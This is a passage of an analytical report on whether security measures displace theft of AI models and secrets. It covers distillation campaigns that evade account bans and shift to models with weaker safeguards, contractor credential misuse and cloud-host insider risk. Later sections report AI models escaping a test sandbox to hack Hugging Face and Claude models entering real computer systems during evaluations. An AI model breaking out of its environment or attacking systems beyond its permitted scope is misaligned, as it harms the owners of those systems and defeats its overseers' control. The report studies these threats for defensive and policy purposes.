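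These vendors responded to better phone security by changing their methods. Several of the 2025 attacks on phones combined three or more flaws to do what had previously taken fewer, so stronger defences may have increased the number of zero-days. Attackers who broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the device, exploited the operating system or hardware underneath rather than general flaws in the sandbox itself. If a target has no substitute, attackers with enough money may pay more to keep attacking it.

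In another change, similar to the theft from RSA, hackers linked to China stole intellectual property from technology companies in 2025. It may have included source code, which the hackers could use to look for new flaws in the companies' products. Charrier and colleagues warn that such thefts also endanger the companies' customers. Again, there is no evidence that the customers' own security led the hackers to target the suppliers instead.

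### Closing DDoS-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, from a few dollars a month. Their customers include teenagers trying to knock opponents out of online games. Police have repeatedly closed booters. The closures remove sellers without making any victim harder to attack, so they test whether other sellers replace the ones who leave.

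In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter websites, which sell denial-of-service attacks. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied five months of internet traffic and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One booter was soon back under a new web address.

The police tried again on a larger scale. On 14 December 2022 they seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those operating, and on 5 May 2023 they seized 11, nine of them for the second time. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results using several independent sources, since none records every attack. The table gives the approximate number of weekly attacks around the first seizure. UDP and TCP are two basic ways of sending data over the internet, and booters are associated mainly with UDP attacks.

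| Source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers (UDP attacks) | 45,000 | 25,000 | −44% |
| AmpPot, another decoy network (UDP attacks) | 80,000 | 40,000 | −50% |
| Netscout, a network security company (UDP attacks) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −30% |
| Netscout (TCP attacks) | 300,000 | 240,000 | −20% |
| Booters' own published figures (all attacks) | 55 million | 45 million | −18% |

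All the declines except the one in TCP attacks were statistically significant. They lasted at most about six weeks, and attacks in the Hopscotch data then rose above their earlier level. The declines may have been partly seasonal, because two of the data sources also showed a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second round of seizures had no significant effect in any of the sources.

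Of the 48 booters seized in the first round, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. The seized sites had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements settled at about 5,000. The number of attacks still recovered, so somebody else must have been supplying them. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all reported attacks, survived both rounds but did not grow unusually fast. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small new booters and possibly to customers using other methods. This is close to perpetrator displacement, which appears to have been nearly complete after six weeks.

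Customers could find alternatives fairly easily. About a quarter of the internet addresses that tried to reach a seized booter also tried at least one other, which suggests that those users already knew of more than one. Britain's National Crime Agency exploited this by setting up fake booters, which warned anyone who registered that DDoS attacks are illegal. The fake sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within about a week of its peak.

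The agency had more success with advertising. From December 2017 to June 2018 it paid a few thousand pounds for Google advertisements that warned British users searching for booters that they could be breaking the law. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

Twenty-three of the 48 booters never came back after the seizures, and one operator wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable". But all 11 booters in the second round returned, typically within two days. Those that the police had seized before had prepared for another seizure, and needed a median of only one hour to get a newly registered address working. Vu and colleagues suspect that takedowns mainly remove the least committed sellers.

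## Distillation campaigns against AI companies

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another lab's outputs, is the only kind of AI theft with a public record of thieves moving in response to a defence. The company has to keep sending requests, often millions of them, to computers that the other lab monitors, so that lab can see some of what the company does after a ban or a new safeguard. A thief who copies a model's weights needs to get in only once and may leave no trace. Almost all of the public record on distillation comes from one victim, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

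Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors covertly distilling Claude. It does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and, like OpenAI, it restricts the use of its outputs to train competing models. Chinese labs get around these rules mainly through proxy services, which open accounts under false identities and resell access.

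### How much distillation Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese labs, which together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

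Replacing a banned account is the simplest form of tactical displacement, since only the login changes while the victim and the model stay the same. It is also very cheap, like registering the new web addresses that let booter sites return within hours of a police seizure.

By September, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives totals for five of them over periods of different lengths, so the last column divides each total by the number of days in its period.

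| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July as Anthropic attributed to it in the entire February report. In February, Anthropic described several new defences, including software to recognise distillation and stricter checks on some types of account. These evidently did not stop the traffic overall, but some of the increase may come from campaigns that Anthropic had previously missed.

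### Moves that followed a defence

Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, another, larger example of tactical displacement.

Anthropic did not publish traffic volumes from before and after the ban, but two of its totals give a rough idea of the trend. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote in a letter dated 10 June that Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic later counted 151 million exchanges for May to July. Even if all 28.8 million came after 1 May, at least 122 million of the later total came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. The comparison fails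 if Anthropic later discovered more of Alibaba's traffic from May, but there is no sign that its bans had reduced the campaign by the end of July.

Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several labs use the same proxy services. Banning one lab's accounts can therefore interrupt another lab's campaign, which would be a small diffusion of benefits while the interruption lasts.

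Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, provides the clearest example of target displacement. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it wanted to copy the hacking skills of leading American models and tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model. Fable has stronger safeguards against hacking requests than other Claude models, and these made the attempt so unproductive that Zhipu eventually gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American lab's leading model. According to Anthropic, they switched expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

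Anthropic reports both Zhipu's failure at its first target and its reason for choosing the second. In each of the spying cases described earlier, at least one of these is unknown. Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, and also to a model from another lab, which moved the problem to a different company. The switch to the other lab mattered more, because Zhipu collected its answers mainly from that lab's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. Anthropic did not name the lab, so outsiders can't judge how much worse its model was for distillation. If that model was nearly as good as Fable at hacking, the safeguard prevented little harm overall.

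The same Anthropic report describes a similar move by people who wanted to use Claude rather than copy it. A life sciences platform gave access to Claude to researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve. Claude refused some sensitive biology requests, so the platform's developers wrote software that sent those requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

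Other labs stayed with Claude and responded to the safeguard by developing new ways to extract its raw reasoning, which Anthropic hides because it is particularly useful for training another model. One lab ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests. Most failed, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. This is another case of tactical displacement, as when email hackers tried one file type after another after Microsoft blocked macros.

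### Transcripts from resellers

A lab can also obtain Claude's outputs without dealing with Anthropic. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and routing services that relayed messages between users and Claude and kept copies. Banning SenseTime's accounts would not stop this supply. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls purchased conversations "an elusive vector" compared with direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop.

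Buying transcripts would count as tactical displacement if SenseTime turned to it because Anthropic had blocked another method. Anthropic attributes the market in transcripts to its own restrictions, since the proxy services that get around them are well placed to save and sell conversations. But it does not report that SenseTime first tried to collect answers itself and failed. SenseTime may have bought transcripts because that was cheaper.

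MiniMax became a reseller itself, which is equally hard to classify. It set up a shell company, with no visible connection to MiniMax, that sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not to any Chinese models, even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the company exists to collect customers' conversations. MiniMax may have set it up in response to bans, but the business would be attractive even without them because customers' fees fund the data collection.

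### A move that no defence caused

MiniMax is also the best-known example of a quick change of target. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax's campaign described in the February report was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

This was what Morgan and colleagues call "switching", not displacement, because no protective measure caused it. A better model had appeared while the old one was no harder to distil than before, and MiniMax would have wanted the new model even if Anthropic had had no defences. In the two-firm example, this is like the goods at B becoming more valuable while security at A stays the same. Zhipu, by contrast, moved from the model it wanted most to ones it had ranked lower, which only a defence explains.

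MiniMax's switch shows how easily a distiller can change targets. Unlike a spy service, which has to learn about each new lab, a distiller can send the same questions to a different model the next day, so even a modest difference in protection between two models could make it switch.

### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024. The targets included models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic.

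According to the agencies, the companies had automated tactical displacement. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, quotes their phrase "automated failover between pathways during blocking attempts", which means that software redirects requests as soon as a lab blocks one route. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), central systems managed requests across several models and providers, and chose routes partly by price. This is close to how the calculating thief behaves in the economic models, except that a program does the calculation.

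CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models. A company that already distils models from every lab has no new labs to target when one improves its defences, but it can send more requests to the others. It could do this if it needs a certain number of good answers and does not much mind which lab they come from.

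Fable 5 was allegedly one of the eighteen models, and the agencies said Moonshot had used it to train Kimi K3. Fable's safeguards therefore seem to have protected its hacking skills from Zhipu without preventing distillation in general.

A banned distiller knows at once that it is time to move. The agencies recommended that labs instead give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. This would be a hidden precaution, like LoJack in cars. Like false recipes planted among a lab's secrets, the degraded answers could make distillers distrust everything they collect, including transcripts from resellers and answers from other labs. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, made a similar argument in an April memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He wrote that as defences improve,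 companies that build on distilled outputs "should have little confidence" in the resulting models.

Such countermeasures have two problems. The advisory reports that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers to detect them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a lab that wrongly suspected an ordinary customer would give that customer worse answers, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

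### The Chinese replies

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba also did not immediately respond to the September accusations. The Chinese government has replied.

In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations as having no factual or legal basis. The ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models too. It also argued that the US government was using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly, and criticised American labs for unfair terms such as broad geographic restrictions.

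The legal objection has some force. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. The charge of double standards is weaker. American developers do build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, but these are open models, which their makers offer for others to use and which developers can get without a false identity. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, the foreign ministry, which replied separately, did not address the allegations against individual companies or dispute the description of how those companies routed their requests.

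Chinese officials took a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to an American official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They made no concrete commitments.

### How good the evidence is

Anthropic has a lot to gain from these accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses, it supports restrictions on selling chips to China, and it argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. In June it asked the government for help against Alibaba while investors, ahead of a stock market listing, were considering how well it could defend its lead. The Zhipu account also flatters Anthropic, because it suggests that Anthropic's best model had stronger safeguards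 than a rival's. Anthropic published no evidence of what Zhipu's employees were thinking. The account of Alibaba's second pool is less flattering, and so easier to believe, because it describes one of Anthropic's bans failing.

Other sources support the general claim that Chinese companies distil American models. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of doing so on a wide scale. AsiaOne carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of them, an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's models to generate training material for Alibaba's Qwen models. Such publications do not prove that anyone used fraudulent accounts or confirm any of the moves that Anthropic described.

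The advisory is not fully independent of Anthropic. According to SecureWorld, it cites industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts and repeats the story of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. The advisory also says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in it that the state directed them.

All these accounts omit undetected campaigns. This matters particularly for displacement, because Anthropic's records look the same whether a lab gives up after a ban or learns to evade detection. Purchased transcripts are either missing from the totals or counted under the customer who first had the conversation. Shared proxy services also make it easy to mistake one lab's requests for another's.

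No source gives the share of blocked traffic that stopped for good. For Zhipu, P would be the number of exchanges with Fable that the safeguards prevented, and M the number that moved elsewhere as a result. Anthropic could estimate P from how fast Zhipu was sending requests before it gave up. But most of M went to the other American lab, and only that lab could count it, so the two labs would have to compare records. Labs already do this to some extent when they share technical signs of distillation. Without that comparison, the episodes show that displacement happens and can happen quickly, but not whether it is usually partial or complete.

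### What distillation yields compared with weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including skills nobody has tested. Distillation gives a company material for improving its own model, but the company still needs a reasonably good starting model, training chips, and engineers. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can transfer selected skills to a smaller system that costs less to run.

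Distillation can work with surprisingly little data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. Anthropic reports that its own distillation experiments produced significant gains in areas such as coding with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected, but it has not published figures. If that is right, harm does not fall in proportion to traffic. A lab that blocked 90 per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still have let 15 million through.

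Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. The American agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy, and the American official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, similarly called it "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress, in a remark quoted by Just Security.

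In July, China's Ministry of Commerce cited the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against distillation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). But MiniMax needed less than a day to start collecting answers from a new model, and a lab can also learn from American models released six months earlier. Lawfare reported DeepSeek's own estimate that its V4 model trailed the best models by three to six months, which leaves time for distillation but doesn't prove that any took place. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results, but only the Chinese labs can do that with their own models.

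Distillation also works only on models that a lab lets people use. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the public. A thief inside the company's network could steal those models too. Still, a distilled model can be dangerous in ways its size does not suggest. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over, and that a distilled model can help with biological or hacking tasks even when the answers collected from Claude contained little about either.

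The distillation campaigns should not be treated as evidence that securing weights has already displaced theft. None of these sources reports that a Chinese lab tried to steal Claude's weights, failed, and turned to distillation. The campaigns began by late 2024, when Ladish was still warning that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights. Better protection for weights could push some thieves towards distillation, but distillation would be least useful to those who want a model the lab has not released.

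## Losses through AI contractors, hosts, evaluators, chip firms and staff

Thieves who go through a lab's staff or suppliers leave much less of a trail than distillers, who have to send queries to the lab's computers. The public record of these thefts consists mostly of court cases, press reports and the labs' own disclosures.

### The record on stolen weights

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. None seems to have come to light in the year since.

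Weights have leaked, however, through people who received them legitimately. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French lab Mistral leaked a version of one of the lab's models. Better security on the labs' own networks would not have prevented either leak, because the labs had already handed over the weights. There is also no sign that anyone had first tried to steal the weights from Meta or Mistral and failed. Like the loss of F-35 designs held by subcontractors, these leaks were weakest-link problems without displacement.

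Some thefts of model weights may have gone unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues mention that hackers infiltrated the email of Microsoft, which hosts models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has reported that those hackers reached any weights.

### Staff who leave

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by one employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the systems that Google's data centres use to train and run large models, including its custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

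While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could copy Google's technology, adapt it and build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, and that the judge found prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000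 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

Ding's theft of 2,000 pages from Google may have done little harm. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". But the theft was worryingly easy. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it succeeded against one of the world's most experienced security departments. An insider working for a competent spy service might never have been prosecuted.

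There is no evidence that Ding's theft was displaced from another target. He had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying, and nobody has suggested that he or a Chinese company first tried to break into Google's servers. Like Ding, A. Q. Khan already had his job when he began to steal.

In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions could discourage companies from buying any American lab's secrets, which would be a diffusion of benefits. But these sanctions came almost three years after Ding left Google, so a buyer in a hurry might not be very worried about them.

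Employees can also take secrets to a rival lab. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was trying to get xAI's secrets by hiring its staff, which OpenAI denied. If xAI's allegations were right, the secrets would have moved from a younger lab to a more established one. A trailing lab may know things that a leader wants, so its algorithmic secrets may be a better target than the quality of its models suggests.

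Lawsuits like these concern files. California, where most of the leading labs are, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a lab can't prevent engineers from leaving with what they remember. If labs make copying files harder, a rival that wants their methods can hire more of their people instead, which would be tactical displacement to a method that is usually legal.

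### Contractors

Labs hire other companies to analyse their web traffic, produce training data and rate their models' answers. In November 2025 a hacker broke into Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, and took data about users of OpenAI's developer platform, such as names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI said the hacker got no passwords, access keys or conversations, and it stopped using Mixpanel. The stolen data included nothing about how OpenAI builds its models, but the email addresses would help someone send developers convincing fake emails.

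A breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training work to labs, had a more direct effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from CAL-CSIC, California's cybersecurity centre, reports that Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners for defensive security work. Members of a private online forum began using the model the day it was announced.

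According to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) reports that the group then guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. The group seems to have needed both the credentials and the Mercor information. Hackers in the RSA case also used information from one supplier to attack a different company, but in the Anthropic case the company attacked was itself a supplier.

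The group reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly for about two weeks, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

This comes closer to displacement than anything else in this part of the record. The group wanted Mythos Preview specifically, Anthropic had closed the normal way to use it, and the group got in with a contractor's credentials instead. If Anthropic had offered the model to everyone, the group would have had no reason to use those credentials, so in that sense the restriction caused tactical displacement. But the group gained only access to the model, which Anthropic could revoke, whereas a thief with the weights could have kept the model forever.

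In August Anthropic confirmed that contractors had obtained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account. A few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a digital password that lets software use a model, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

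Anthropic and Bloomberg may be describing the same incident, since their accounts match on the model, the month and the type of route. But Bloomberg's contractor evaluated models and Anthropic's labelled data, so these may be separate incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, thezvi (2026) considers distillation the most worrying possible use of the key, though there is no evidence that anyone used it that way.

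The same disclosures revealed a much larger weakness in the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and outside companies, not Anthropic, vetted them. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled the platforms' filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, along with the logging of suspicious requests. During that time the workers had about 133 million exchanges with Claude, and most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations.

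Anthropic later had another Claude model search all the human messages for dangerous biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The search looked for help with weapons, so it does not show whether anyone was collecting answers for a rival or learning about Anthropic's methods. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. This matters for displacement because a spy service that can place its own people at a vendor doesn't have to guess which lab engineers would take a bribe, although vendor staff know far less than the engineers.

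### Cloud hosts

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement with Microsoft in November 2025, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy.

The policy promised that Claude's weights would be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups and "corporate espionage teams". The promise excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these insiders as those who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

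Habryka reasoned that an executive at one of the hosts could order an espionage team to examine the machines running Claude, and that a competent team with unlimited physical access could probably extract the weights. His main complaint was that Anthropic's policy seemed to promise protection against corporate espionage teams that the company did not have. Any espionage team at a host would be a team of that kind. He thought an attempt unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three hosts would consider one worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

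Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the same protections applied in cloud environments as everywhere else, with no exceptions for the hosts. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because people with authorised access at a partner company count as insiders.

Habryka objected that on this reading the exception could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he meant only people with authorised access to the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic. He did not know all the details of Anthropic's vetting, but he believed the company was well protected against everyone else at the hosts, including people with physical access to the machines. Habryka doubted that Anthropic was well protected against them.

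The technical disagreement is about what someone with physical access to a server can do. A commenter pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives Amazon's staff, however senior, no way to read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps. The reply was that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such designs. Anthropic had published a paper on the protections a data centre would need to prevent this, and Habryka took this to mean that existing protections fell short.

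Nobody in this dispute alleged that a host had taken anything. The dispute is about the exposure of model weights to people who already work beside a copy, so a theft by one of them would not have been displaced from Anthropic. Displacement would more likely involve a spy service recruiting one of these people after failing to get into Anthropic.

A thief who can choose which host to attack benefits whenever a lab adds one. Suppose an attack on the weights would succeed 5 per cent of the time at each of two hosts and 20 per cent of the time at a third. The thief will attack the third, so further security improvements at the other two make no difference. Habryka suspected that Microsoft was the weakest of the three, but said he was not at all confident.

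The one confirmed break-in in 2026 at a company that stores AI models was carried out by AI models, not a human thief. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models, most of them free to download. According to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the company announced on 16 July that it had detected an automated attack on its systems, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. OpenAI was testing the models internally in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet connection. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the models broke out and used a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had not directed this and did not notice for several days.

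The models tried to pass the test using what they took. Most weights on Hugging Face are public, so stealing them would have been pointless. The attack suggests a new kind of displaced offender, the AI agent itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that when an AI agent cannot complete a task as intended, it will often look for other ways, including ones outside the permitted scope. If a lab blocks an agent's access to one system, the agent may therefore attack another, and agents can try alternatives much faster than a spy service.

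### Evaluators

Outside evaluators sometimes test models without their usual safeguards, because the safeguards would hide what the models can do. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during such tests. The evaluator's test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but it was misconfigured, and the models were told in their instructions that they were offline. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

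These incidents involved exposure at an evaluator. The victims were the organisations whose systems the models entered, and no one took Claude's weights or Anthropic's secrets. The misconfiguration still matters to a thief because the same environments give access to unreleased models without safeguards. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three labs involved one testing company. If several labs rely on the same evaluator, a thief who gets into its systems may be able to use all their models, just as the theft from RSA endangered thousands of its customers.

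The timing makes the July incidents look like displacement. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. According to Anthropic, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Most teams had met their goals by early summer. Anthropic later admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, particularly those that other companies ran.

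Anthropic improved its security in the spring, and three incidents at an evaluator it had overlooked came to light in the summer. The models were already in the evaluator's environment, and the internet connection was already open. Nobody had tried to get into Anthropic, failed, and moved to the evaluator. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, so some may have happened before it finished improving its security, or even before it started. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not said what period its review of 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

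Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside evaluators, then resumed them under new rules. By default, evaluators must run tests without internet access and keep API keys outside the test environment. They should also check the configuration before every test and have the model look for ways out of the environment under close human supervision.

Some evaluators now work inside the labs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. Evaluators who use the lab's own systems don't need a separate test environment, which might be easier for a thief to enter. But they learn things that outsiders don't, and an organisation that works inside two rival labs may know secrets of both. No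 public report suggests that anyone has tried to steal from these evaluators or recruit them.

### Chip firms and their suppliers

Thefts from chip companies have a longer record in the courts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy*, Hao Zhang stole trade secrets between 2010 and 2015 from Avago and Skyworks, which both made radio components for phones. Zhang also obtained patents in his own name using information he knew came from Avago, and the court ordered him to pay restitution to both companies.

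Zhang's espionage convictions, unlike Ding's, rested on a proven link to the Chinese state. He also stole from two competitors, Avago and Skyworks, during the same period. Better security at Avago would have protected Avago, but it could hardly have displaced the theft to Skyworks, since he was stealing from Skyworks anyway. He behaved like the thief in the two-firm example who is able to make two attempts.

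A more recent case concerns TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process, then its newest. One had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Prosecutors alleged that he got the information from former colleagues to help his new employer improve its machines and win more of TSMC's business. In December they also charged the subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft.

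According to the prosecutors, the secrets came from inside TSMC, and the supplier was the company that stood to benefit. The supplier was therefore not a weak link in the usual sense, and better security at TSMC's suppliers would not have prevented the loss. The alleged aim was to sell TSMC a better machine, not to copy its chips. Another chipmaker's process would be no use for that, so the supplier would be unlikely to switch to a different victim.

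Chip export restrictions have caused more displacement than any security measure at a chip company is known to have caused. The Next Web reports that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China. This smuggling exists only because the United States stopped companies from openly selling the best chips to China. It is therefore tactical displacement, although the smuggled goods are chips that someone has paid for, not stolen designs. Smuggling also makes design theft less attractive, because smuggled chips can be used immediately, while stolen designs are useless without a factory that can make the chips.

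### Why the cases cannot measure displacement

Measuring displacement would require counts of attempted thefts at a lab and at its suppliers, before and after the lab improved its security. Nobody publishes these. Court cases cover only thefts that were discovered, traced to a person and prosecuted, and they almost never mention failed attempts, which would be the best evidence of displacement.

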